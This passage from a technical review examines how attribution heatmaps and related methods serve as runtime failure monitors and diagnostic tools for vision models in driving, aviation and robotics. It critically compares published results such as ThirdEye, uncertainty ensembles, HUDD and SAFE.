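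None of these experiments involved drivers or pilots, and none compared an alarm with and without a heatmap while a recogniser was failing. Older research on visual inspection gives a reason for caution. According to Müller, highlighting helped inspectors when the system was right, but when it was wrong, they missed targets outside the highlighted area and reported targets that weren't there.

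## Can attributions warn of an abnormal situation?

Software can check heatmaps automatically when an operator has only seconds to react and no time to study them. It records what a model's attributions look like in normal operation and raises an alarm when they depart from that pattern. A lane-keeping network, for example, may usually rely on the two edges of the road. If its heatmap suddenly spreads over trees and sky, something may be wrong even though the steering still looks reasonable. This kind of check is called a runtime monitor because it runs alongside the model, and it doesn't require the correct output.

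The approach assumes that dangerous situations change the attributions and that harmless ones mostly don't, but both assumptions can fail. The bees on a feeder that classifiers labelled "hummingbird" might well produce normal attributions for that label, because feeders also appeared in many training photographs of hummingbirds. A heatmap can also shift after a change to the image that nobody would notice, which could cause a false alarm.

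### How good is an alarm?

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 one-second stretches of driving, and 20 of them lead to a failure. It raises an alarm in 18 of the 20 and in 49 of the other 980. Its recall, the share of failures it catches, is 18/20 = 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of alarms that are followed by a failure, is 18/67 = 27 per cent. Its false-alarm rate is 49/980 = 5 per cent.

The F3 score combines precision P and recall R into one number and gives recall much more weight, since a missed failure costs more than a false alarm:

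F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

Here F3 is 0.73, or 73 on the 0 to 100 scale that the studies below use. F3 depends heavily on how common failures are in the test. A monitor that raises an alarm every second would score only 17 in this example, but 91 if half of the stretches led to a failure.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. But a monitor with a good AUROC may still have no threshold good enough to use.

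### ThirdEye

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built such a monitor for DAVE-2, a convolutional network that drives a car in a simulator at 30 miles per hour. DAVE-2 turns each camera image into a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side, rather than a class label. The heatmap therefore explains an angle, and a failure means that the car leaves the track. Results could be quite different for a network that labels cyclists.

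For every image, ThirdEye computes a SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies and reduces it to a single score. Stocco and colleagues tried three kinds:

- **Average.** The mean value of the heatmap over all pixels.
- **Change over time.** The mean difference between two successive heatmaps.
- **Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to do this with heatmaps from normal driving. It compresses each heatmap to just two numbers. A heatmap that it rebuilds badly is probably unusual.

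ThirdEye then takes the highest score in each one-second window. To set the threshold, it fits a Gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving in sunshine. This distribution covers positive numbers and has a density proportional to x^(κ−1) e^(−x/θ), where κ controls the shape and θ the scale. The threshold is the value below which 95 per cent of the fitted distribution lies, so about 5 per cent of normal windows should cause a false alarm. That is about one every 20 seconds, or 180 per hour. Drivers would not tolerate so many false alarms, but the rate might be acceptable if each alarm only made the car slow down for a moment.

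The test covered 71 laps with 349 failures. About a third of the failures happened in fog, rain, snow or darkness, none of which were in DAVE-2's training data. The rest happened in sunshine, with 20 deliberately damaged versions of the network, such as ones trained with wrong labels. Stocco and colleagues checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure. For comparison, they used SelfOracle, an autoencoder trained on the camera images without any information from the steering network.

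| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThirdEye, average | 55% | 89% | 83 |
| ThirdEye, change over time | 44% | 99% | 85 |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 44% | 96% | 85 |
| Image autoencoder | 31% | 86% | 57 |

Replacing the highest score in each window with the mean lowered the change score's F3 from 85 to 61, so the warning seems to come mostly from a short spike.

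Stocco and colleagues' explanation for the average score doesn't fit the alarm rule. They expect a heatmap to have high values concentrated on the road in normal driving, and lower, more scattered values before a failure, which should lower the average. But the alarm goes off only when a score rises above the threshold. Since the average score still caught 89 per cent of the failures, it must have risen before most of them, at least briefly. This may be because software often rescales each heatmap so that its brightest pixel has the value 1. A scattered heatmap can then have a higher average than a concentrated one, even if its original values were lower.

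The formula for change over time is also odd because it averages the signed differences between two heatmaps, so increases and decreases cancel out. If all the attribution moved from the left edge of the road to the right edge, the result would be zero. Signed differences can also be negative, which a Gamma distribution doesn't allow, so the software may take absolute values. The monitor may work well anyway, but its success is weak evidence that a network "looks away" from the road before it fails.

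### The re-test

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), two of whom worked on ThirdEye, tested it again in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They compared it with two ways of measuring the steering network's uncertainty, using 265 failures from the same collection of simulations.

The first is an ensemble. Several copies of the network start training from different random weights, and each then computes a steering angle for every image. If the angles are y₁ to y_N and their mean is ȳ, the alarm score is their variance:

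(1/N) Σ (yₙ − ȳ)²

The copies tend to agree on familiar roads and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. It runs the network many times on the same image, switches off a random 5 per cent of the units each time, and measures how much the angle varies.

| F3 score | Severe changes in weather and light | Milder weather | Damaged networks | Average |
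| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThirdEye, change over time | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| Image autoencoder | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

In the re-test, the image autoencoder now beats ThirdEye, and the ensembles beat both. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed scores to the time windows. The earlier tests counted 15 frames as one second, although different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates. The re-test used each lap's actual frame rate.

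The thresholds probably mattered as well. In 2022, both monitors used the 95 per cent threshold. The re-test tried five thresholds, from 95 to 99.999 per cent, and reported the best one for each method. ThirdEye did best at 95 per cent and the autoencoder at 99 per cent. The autoencoder's precision rose from 31 per cent in the first study to 60 per cent, while its recall fell slightly. ThirdEye's precision fell from 44 to 24 per cent.

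The original gap between ThirdEye and the autoencoder may also have been too large. For severe weather and darkness, the 2022 results list the autoencoder's average precision as 23 per cent, its recall as 87 per cent and its F3 as 33, but an F3 calculated from that precision and recall is 68. Averaging over different weather conditions can cause such a difference, but for ThirdEye's best setting the listed and calculated scores agree closely. With 68 in place of 33, the autoencoder's overall F3 would have been 69 instead of 57.

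The re-test also has weaknesses. The thresholds were chosen using results on the test failures, which nobody can do before deployment, so every method looks better than it would in practice. The ensembles also consist of newly trained steering networks, while ThirdEye monitored the original ones. But the ensembles' lead of 24 to 28 points over ThirdEye is large, and they did well at every threshold.

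The ensembles are also faster. An ensemble of five needed 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as the ensembles because it has to compute gradients for 20 noisy copies of each image, whereas an ensemble only needs forward passes.

ThirdEye still beat the image autoencoder on the damaged networks, by 84 to 57. A monitor that uses only the camera image has little to detect when a faulty network drives on a sunny road, at least until the car is in an odd position. Heatmaps depend on the network, so they can reveal a fault inside it. Uncertainty estimates can too, and on these networks even dropout scored higher than ThirdEye.

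### Training a monitor on past errors

ThirdEye learns only from normal driving. With a record of the model's errors, a monitor can instead learn which heatmaps go with large ones. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict the error in a steering network's angle. One version of the second network took heatmaps as input and another took the camera images. The researchers counted an error above five degrees as unsafe.

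| Steering-wheel angle | Unsafe cases caught from heatmaps | Unsafe cases caught from camera images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 30 degrees | 42% | 18% |
| 30 to 60 degrees | 56% | 51% |
| 60 to 90 degrees | 68% | 68% |

The heatmaps helped on nearly straight roads but made no difference in sharp turns, where the steering network was least accurate. These figures show recall but not false-alarm rates, so some of the advantage could come from the monitor simply predicting larger errors and raising more alarms. The monitor also started from the steering network's convolutional layers. Mohseni and colleagues call their results preliminary.

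### Foreign images and unusual concepts

For classifiers, an abnormal situation often means an image unlike the training data. *GAIA* (2023) tries to detect such images using the gradients of the class scores with respect to the feature maps, computed for every class and not only the predicted one. It turns the gradients for each feature map into a measure of abnormality, and the alarm score is the square root of the sum of the squares of these measures. In four sets of tests, its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.99, and neither version was always better. The alarm score is not a test of whether the label is wrong, because a classifier may correctly label a strange-looking photograph of a cyclist and mislabel an ordinary one.

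Dreyer and colleagues use concepts instead of single gradients, which makes the alarm itself easier to interpret. Their method, PCX (Prototypical Concept-based Explanations), starts from an image's relevance profile, a list ν with one number per internal feature. For every class, PCX describes the profiles of the training images by a mixture of bell-shaped Gaussian distributions:

p(ν) = λ₁N₁(ν) + λ₂N₂(ν) + …

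The weights λ add up to one. Each distribution N stands for one typical way of recognising the class, such as flamingos seen close up or from far away, and its centre is a "prototype". A new image with a low value of log p(ν) is an outlier.

Suppose that in typical photographs of cyclists the wheel contributes 3.0 on average and lane markings contribute 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a new photograph, the wheel contributes 1.0, which is 4 standard deviations below its average, and the lane markings contribute 2.7, which is 5 above theirs. If the two vary independently, log p(ν) is ½ × (4² + 5²) = 20.5 lower than for the prototype, so the photograph is a clear outlier. The individual differences also show that the network relied less than usual on the wheel and more than usual on the lane markings. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' examples, the network relied more than usual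 on water and less than usual on the colour red to recognise a flamingo.

However, a prototype shows what is typical of the network, which can include its mistakes. Some prototypes showed tigers for the class "tiger cat" and buses for "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage. Others contained shortcuts, such as fences in front of white wolves. A monitor built on these prototypes would accept a wolf that the network recognised by the fence. Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes first and remove those that are based on bad evidence.

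### Checking for the features of a runway

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, Stanford, May 2026) applies a similar idea to aircraft landing. The model is a vision transformer trained to find the four corners of a runway in an image. A sparse dictionary of 512 features describes each of its patch tokens using at most eight features.

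The researchers first sorted the features into content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and style, such as haze or the colours of a particular simulator. The images came from two simulators and two satellite services. A feature counted as content if it was active about equally often in all four sources, and as style if it was common in some and rare in others. The researchers split the features at the median, so half count as content by definition. Content features accounted for about 82 per cent of the network's reliance, measured by a feature's average strength times its weight in the last step.

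The monitor then checks which features are active in the parts of the image that the network used to locate the corners. With aⱼ = 1 if feature j is active and 0 if it isn't, the estimated probability that the network has found what it needs is

σ(b + Σ βⱼaⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The weights βⱼ can't be negative, and the constant b can't be positive. An active feature can therefore only raise the probability, and an image that activates no useful feature triggers an alarm. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero. In a typical setting, 34 of the 512 features remained, 78 per cent of them content features, and the AUROC was 0.96.

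The normal test images showed a runway, and the researchers made the abnormal ones by cropping the same kinds of pictures so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. The monitor therefore learned to tell images with a complete runway from images without one, which is much easier than recognising that the network has misplaced a corner. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, so many dangerous errors may occur in images where the runway is clearly visible and all the expected features are active.

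Reliance on content didn't predict accuracy either. In a second network, trained from scratch, content accounted for 80 per cent of its reliance, almost the same as in the first, but its median error was 3.2 pixels. The four image sources may also share a style. If all of them show clear skies, a feature for clear skies counts as content, and clouds could then cause false alarms.

This monitor checks whether a feature is present, not how much it contributed to the result, so strictly speaking it uses activations rather than attributions. Its main advantage over an ensemble is that its alarm can show which features are missing. Valentin and colleagues recommend using it alongside ensembles and similar monitors.

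### Monitors that use no attributions

A detector's most dangerous failure is often a missed object, and attribution is poorly suited to this case. Even D-RISE needs someone to draw a box around the missed object first, and a monitor in operation has no way to locate the object.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) therefore trains a monitor directly on examples of missed people. The monitor, KGFP, compares the internal features of the YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general vision model. Two small networks convert the features into lists of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the detector has found every person in the image, and in different directions when it has missed someone. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a completely unfamiliar input should trigger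 the alarm.

On ordinary photographs from COCO, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. Among the images that KGFP accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent. KGFP's AUROC was 0.929, while three methods that only look for unusual features scored between 0.525 and 0.543. Most of the missed people were in images that weren't unusual.

KGFP had an advantage here because it learned from labelled failures, unlike the three other methods. A simpler network that also learned from labels, but used only the DINO features, raised the detection rate to 69.1 per cent. Some of KGFP's improvement may also come from rejecting crowded scenes, which contain more people to miss. Comparing KGFP with a monitor that only estimates the number of people would show whether it does.

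The benefit was smaller in unfamiliar conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people the detector found rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Across six unusual kinds of image, including sketches and tattoos, it rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent, so the detector still missed most of the people in the accepted images.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, October 2026) shows how hard the task can be. It describes a monitor that records five simple statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for each feature map of a lidar detector. A small network uses these statistics from four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed an object on the road ahead. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the frames with a missed object, the false-alarm rate fell from 81.8 to 75.9 per cent.

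Of 1,000 test frames, about 152 contain a missed object. At this threshold, the monitor would raise 145 correct alarms and 644 false ones, a precision of 18 per cent. Random alarms would have a precision of 15 per cent. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM only as one signal among several. The detector's own confidence did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and the detector is usually highly confident about at least one of the others.

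### Does looking inside the model help at all?

A monitor that predicts failures well from a model's internal features is unnecessary if the model's outputs are enough to predict them. Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested for this in two driving models in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026). LaneSegNet draws a map of the lanes from camera images, and VAD plans a path for the next three seconds. For each model, they trained one monitor on internal features, one on information visible from outside the model, and one on both. For LaneSegNet, the outside information was the map it had drawn. For VAD, it was the planned path, the driving command and the state of the car, such as its motion.

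| Failure to predict | Internal features | Outside information | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane map inaccurate by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The numbers are AUROCs. Adding the internal features to the outside information brought no clear improvement in any test. The second row may favour the outside monitor, because the failure is defined by the same planned path that the monitor receives. But the result was similar for contact with the road edge, which the monitor could not work out from its inputs because it had no map.

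Whether the internal features look valuable depends on what they are compared with. When failure meant either a large deviation from the human driver's path or a collision, the internal features scored 0.844. That was higher than the planned path with the driving command (0.815) or the state of the car with the driving command (0.753), but lower than all the outside information together (0.900).

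A monitor can also score highly by recognising difficult situations instead of failures. When Advani and colleagues defined a failure as heading in the wrong direction by more than 10 degrees, the driving command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. A heatmap monitor could score highly for the same reason, for example if heatmaps look different in bends and the car leaves the track mostly there.

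The audit covers two models and fairly simple monitors, so a more elaborate monitor might extract more from the internal features. The audit didn't test attributions, but the same procedure would work for them. One would train a monitor on the outputs, the activations and an estimate of uncertainty, then add the attributions and see whether it catches more failures at the same false-alarm rate. None of the attribution monitors described above has passed such a test.

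### What attribution can add

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from some attributions. In the last layer of many classifiers, feature j contributes wⱼaⱼ to the class score, its activation times a fixed weight. Suppose a monitor measures how many standard deviations each contribution lies from its normal mean. If the activation has the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ, the weight cancels out:

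|wⱼaⱼ − wⱼμⱼ| / (|wⱼ|σⱼ) = |aⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ

For a given class, monitoring contributions then raises the same alarms as monitoring activations, except that it ignores features with a weight of zero.

In earlier layers, the effect of a feature on the score varies from image to image, so attributions can differ from activations in more than scale. They add no information to what is already in the image and the network, but they may present it in a more useful form. When Dreyer and colleagues plotted images of eight cat-like classes by their features, the classes formed more distinct groups with relevance than with activations. Relevance filters out active features that don't affect the label, which could make it easier to define what is normal for a class from few images. This result doesn't show whether relevance also leads to better alarms than an ensemble.

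Attributions are more clearly useful once an alarm has gone off, because they can show an engineer where to look. A variance of steering angles shows only that something is wrong. *RAPT* (2026), a monitor for humanoid robots, uses attributions in this way. One model predicts the robot's sensor readings and raises an alarm when the real readings are too unlikely. Integrated gradients then attribute this unlikelihood to individual readings over the preceding moments, which shows which of them departed from normal first. This calculation is slow, but it runs only after an alarm, so its speed matters much less than in ThirdEye, which computes a heatmap for every frame.

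## Can attributions show why a model failed?

After an alarm or a failed test, an engineer needs to know the cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) uses "root cause" to mean a source of a defect whose removal reduces or ends the defect. To show that something all the failures share is a root cause, the engineer has to remove it and check whether the failures decrease or stop.

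Diagnosis therefore takes several steps. Engineers collect the failures, group those that seem to have gone wrong in the same way, and name what each group has in common. They then change the images or the training data to test whether this shared feature caused the failures, and repair the model. Attributions can help with grouping and naming, and some researchers also use them for the repair.

### Grouping failures with HUDD

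A test set can contain thousands of failures, too many for anyone to study one heatmap at a time. Fahmy and colleagues developed HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensors for car interiors. The method resembles the clustering that exposed the source tag on horse photographs, but it clusters only the failures and compares heatmaps of the network's inner layers instead of heatmaps of the input image. It works as follows:

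1. For every test image that the network gets wrong, LRP computes the relevance of each neuron in each layer. In one convolutional layer of AlexNet, the design behind most of the networks tested, this gives a table of 169 positions by 256 feature maps.
2. HUDD rescales each layer's values to the range 0 to 1. The distance between two failures a and b in that layer is √Σ(Hₐ − H_b)², summed over all the entries of their two tables.
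3. Each failure starts as its own cluster. HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, and picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting gains little. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
4. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster, typically five, and names what they share.
5. The engineers gather new, unlabelled images. HUDD assigns each one to the cluster that contains the most similar failure, up to a limit per cluster.
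6. The engineers label only the selected images. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, then retrains the network on these images and the original training set.

The limit in step 5 is about 0.3 times the number of failures in the cluster, so a cluster of 100 failures gets 30 new images. This assumes that the new images contain the same problems in the same proportions as the test set.

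The choice of layer in step 3 can be biased towards layers with fewer neurons. The distance is a sum over all the entries in a table, so these layers tend to have smaller distances and can look tighter for that reason alone.

For a network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze, two clusters contained eyes whose pupils were barely visible, and two contained gaze angles close to the boundary between two classes. In a fifth, the eyes looked straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. These failures need different repairs. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) recommends retraining for borderline cases and gaps in the training data, but a missing class has to be added to the network, and unrealistic faces are a fault in the simulator that produced the images.

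### How much did the heatmaps contribute?

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four used simulated images, and the eyeglasses and traffic-sign networks used real ones. The last column shows the better result from two comparison methods, which used the same number of labelled images but chose them at random.

| Network's task | Failures | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After random choice |
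| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

Adding training images raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but choosing them with HUDD was only 0.3 to 2.1 points better than choosing them at random, so most of the improvement came from the extra data. For head position and facial landmarks, the original training images showed only six simulated faces, and the new images added two more.

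Even this small lead may be slightly overstated, because HUDD selects new images that resemble failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set. A test set that played no part in the selection would give a fairer comparison.

The clusters reduce inspection work. With five images per cluster, an engineer looks at between 1.5 and 23 per cent of the failures. Computing the clusters took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, so it can run overnight.

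To check whether the clusters reflected likely causes, the researchers used the simulator's settings, such as the angle of the head. They counted a cluster as explained if a setting known to cause difficulty varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failures, and the setting's average within the cluster was close to a difficult value. About 87 per cent of the gaze clusters met this standard, as did 88 per cent of those for head position and 57 per cent of those for open or closed eyes. Some of the remaining clusters had a visible theme. In two head-position clusters, for example, the faces showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images.

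A small cluster can meet such a standard partly by chance, since only one of several settings has to fit. Comparing the clusters with random groups of failures would show how often this happens.

A feature shared by the failures may also be common in images that the model gets right. Suppose a detector misses the cyclist in 200 of 10,000 photographs, and 150 of the 200 show a wet road. If 7,500 of all the photographs show wet roads, the failure rate is 2 per cent on both wet and dry roads, so the wet road doesn't explain the misses. If only 1,000 do, the rate is 15 per cent on wet roads and about 0.6 per cent on dry ones. Rain is then a plausible cause, though the cause could be the reflections, the dark sky or the cyclist's hood. Someone who looks only at the failures can't tell whether 7,500 or 1,000 of the photographs show wet roads.

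### Are heatmaps the best way to group failures?

The same research group had also developed SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), which groups failures by how the images look, without using the failing network. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 combinations of methods based on the two approaches, using six networks that included ones for steering, locating cars and detecting unattended children.

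This time the researchers knew the cause of each failure because they took images that a network classified correctly and added blur, noise, darkness, a face mask or another disturbance until it failed. They measured the purity of each cluster, which is the largest share of its images that have the same cause of failure. They counted a cause as found if it accounted for at least 90 per cent of the images in some cluster.

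Every combination in the table groups images using UMAP and DBSCAN. UMAP compresses each image's features to two numbers while keeping similar images close together. DBSCAN then treats dense regions as clusters and leaves out isolated images. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 are general image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

| Features used for grouping | Average purity | Planted causes found |
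| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% |
| HUDD's heatmaps of an inner layer | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| LRP heatmaps of the input | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| Autoencoder | 62.9% | 54.6% |

The results depended on the grouping tools as well as the features. When PCA replaced UMAP, the share of causes found fell from 96.7 to 54.6 per cent for VGG-16 and from 76.7 to 15.8 per cent for HUDD's heatmaps. The comparison covers HUDD's heatmaps but not the complete method, because the researchers had dropped HUDD's original clustering algorithm after a preliminary test.

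Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps do badly when a cause affects every pixel. If two photographs are equally blurred but have shadows on different parts of the face, the network may respond to different regions, and the heatmaps then fall into different clusters. Such causes, namely noise, blur, darkness and a change of scale, make up 24 of the 29 planted causes, so a test with more masks, hands and other local obstructions might have narrowed the gap.

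But this explanation is incomplete, because HUDD's heatmaps found every planted cause for gaze direction and for locating cars, even though all of those causes affected the entire image. The heatmaps' clusters were less pure, so an engineer would also have had to look through many mixed groups.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. A second table in the same paper lists the purity of HUDD's heatmaps as 99 per cent on three of the networks, but the detailed results list it as 59 to 70 per cent. If the second table is right, heatmaps do almost as well as general features on those networks.

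On failures that nobody had planted, the heatmaps gave the purest clusters, at 92 per cent compared with 87 per cent for VGG-16. However, they revealed only 91 per cent of the causes, while VGG-16 revealed all of them. The test covered only three networks, and the researchers had inferred the causes from simulator settings, such as a gaze angle near a class boundary. The results suggest that heatmaps are more useful when a network fails on an ordinary image than when the image is visibly damaged.

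Attaoui and colleagues recommend the VGG-16 combination, mainly because it handles uncommon causes best. In a further test, it found 85 per cent of the causes that were less common than the median, although no combination did well on causes behind fewer than 5 per cent of the failures. It also split the planted causes into 174 clusters, about six for each cause it found. The researchers estimate that it saves 91 per cent of the inspection work, assuming that an animation of a whole cluster takes no longer to view than a single image. Looking at five images per cluster would mean viewing up to 870 of the roughly 2,000 images.

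### When a heatmap only restates the failure

Some papers diagnose a model's failure from a few heatmaps without testing the diagnosis. In *FireRescue* (December 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on 15,980 images of fires and rescue operations, many taken by drones. A standard YOLOv12 detector missed some fire engines that their modified version found. The standard detector's Grad-CAM heatmaps showed almost no response at the missed vehicles, and the researchers write that this "clearly reveal[s] the reason" for the misses.

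However, a weak response at the fire engine is very nearly what it means for a detector to miss one. At most, the blank area suggests that the network itself failed, and that it did not find the vehicle only for a later clean-up step to delete the box. It doesn't show why the response was weak. Smoke, distance, an unusual vehicle or a cluttered background could all produce the same blank area, but changing the photograph could tell them apart:

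| Suspected cause | Change | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle is too small | Enlarge the area around it | The detector finds it |
| Smoke hides it | Add smoke to vehicles that the detector finds | Confidence falls as the smoke thickens |
| The background is distracting | Move the vehicle to a background where the detector finds others | The detector finds it |
| The threshold is too high | Leave the image alone and list the low-confidence boxes | One of them fits the vehicle |

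Making the same edits to vehicles the detector already finds would show whether the editing itself causes errors. The same change would also have to make the detector find many vehicles it had missed, since success on a single one could be luck.

Xu and colleagues draw a second doubtful conclusion from the heatmaps. Where the standard detector mistook ordinary lorries for fire engines, they saw a mixture of red and green and took it as a sign that the network was uncertain which class was correct. But on the usual colour scale, green means a weaker response than red. Comparing the scores for the two classes, or making a separate heatmap for each, would test their interpretation directly.

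### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People often begin diagnosing a model's failure with a suspicion, such as that the network relies on the hospital's tag in an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations help when people have no such suspicion. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to assess X-rays of knees and to recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they paired one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

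To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured what percentage switched to the class tied to the cue. A network counted as flawed if more than 85 per cent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did for every cue and class.

They then compared the heatmaps of flawed and normal networks in three situations:

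- **The image contains the cue and the user knows about it.** The heatmaps of flawed networks revealed the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blurred background.
- **The image doesn't contain the cue.** The heatmaps did not reliably distinguish flawed networks from normal ones.
- **The image contains the cue but the network is normal.** Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the cue anyway, which would cause a false alarm.

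The second situation is the hardest to deal with, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't there. An engineer who checks only untagged X-rays may approve a network that depends on tags.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who received no warning about possible shortcuts did not detect them with any of the explanations, which included SmoothGrad heatmaps and TCAV's concept scores. Among those who were warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Heatmaps did help people in some of the experiments described earlier, including the one with huskies, but the snow behind a husky is easy to see and recognise as a shortcut.

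Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the heatmaps may contain evidence people can't see. They trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the flawed networks from their explanations, and tested it on networks it had not seen. Guessing would be right half the time.

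| Planted cue | All images | Class tied to the cue, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Software could recognise most of the flawed networks from their heatmaps for the affected class, even when the cue was not in the picture. However, the software had learned from 70 flawed networks, all with the same planted cue. An engineer who has one network and does not suspect a flaw has no such examples. The result shows that heatmaps can contain evidence of a flaw, at least for toy images, but not yet how to use that evidence to find an unknown shortcut.

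A more practical approach is to search for images where an unsuspected cue is likely to appear. Clustering a whole dataset can help, as it did with the horse photographs, because it doesn't depend on which images an engineer happens to open. Once an engineer suspects a cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the heatmap on an image that contains it, for the class it may be tied to.

### Repairing a model through its attributions

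If a network relies on the wrong region, one possible repair is to punish it for doing so during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in 2017 in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the pixels that should not matter, with Aᵢ = 1 for these and 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

classification error + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × gᵢ)²

where gᵢ is the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities of all classes with respect to pixel i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one test, they added grey squares to pictures of handwritten digits. The shade of the square matched the digit in training but was random in testing, which caused many errors. The penalty restored most of the lost accuracy.

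The penalty can also be low while the network still uses the cue. Where the score has saturated, as in the earlier one-pixel example, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero too. In the clothing experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, their penalty similarly improved the heatmaps much more than the accuracy.

A penalty on regions also requires someone to know the shortcut and mark it in the training images. It doesn't help against a colour cast or compression traces, because these cover the object as well as the background.

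Changing the data avoids some of these problems. For the hospital tag, engineers could paste tags onto X-rays from every age group, so that the tag no longer predicts the answer. Adebayo and colleagues mention a method by Plumb and colleagues that finds spurious associations and weakens them with extra training images. The best way to check any repair is to repeat the test that exposed the flaw. If adding the tag used to switch 85 per cent of the labels and now switches almost none, the network has stopped relying on the tag, at least in images like these. Accuracy on untagged images shows whether the network has learned something useful instead.

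### Failures that unfold over time

Robots and vehicles often fail over several seconds, so a diagnosis also has to find when the failure began. *RAPT*, the humanoid-robot monitor described earlier, traces an anomaly back to particular sensor readings and moments. A sudden push should appear as a short burst, whereas signs of a failing motor may build up gradually.

A language model then receives a summary of these attributions, along with the joint movements, a description of the task and, in one version, a camera image. It chooses among 21 possible causes, such as a collision, an unexpected load or a communication delay. On 16 real failures of a Unitree G1 robot, its first choice was right up to 75 per cent of the time. The correct cause was among its top three choices in 14 cases without the image and in all 16 with it. Since the language model also received the joint movements, these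 results don't show how much the attributions helped. The developers use the diagnosis as a hypothesis for a person to check. The monitor also helped them notice wrongly tuned wrist motors.

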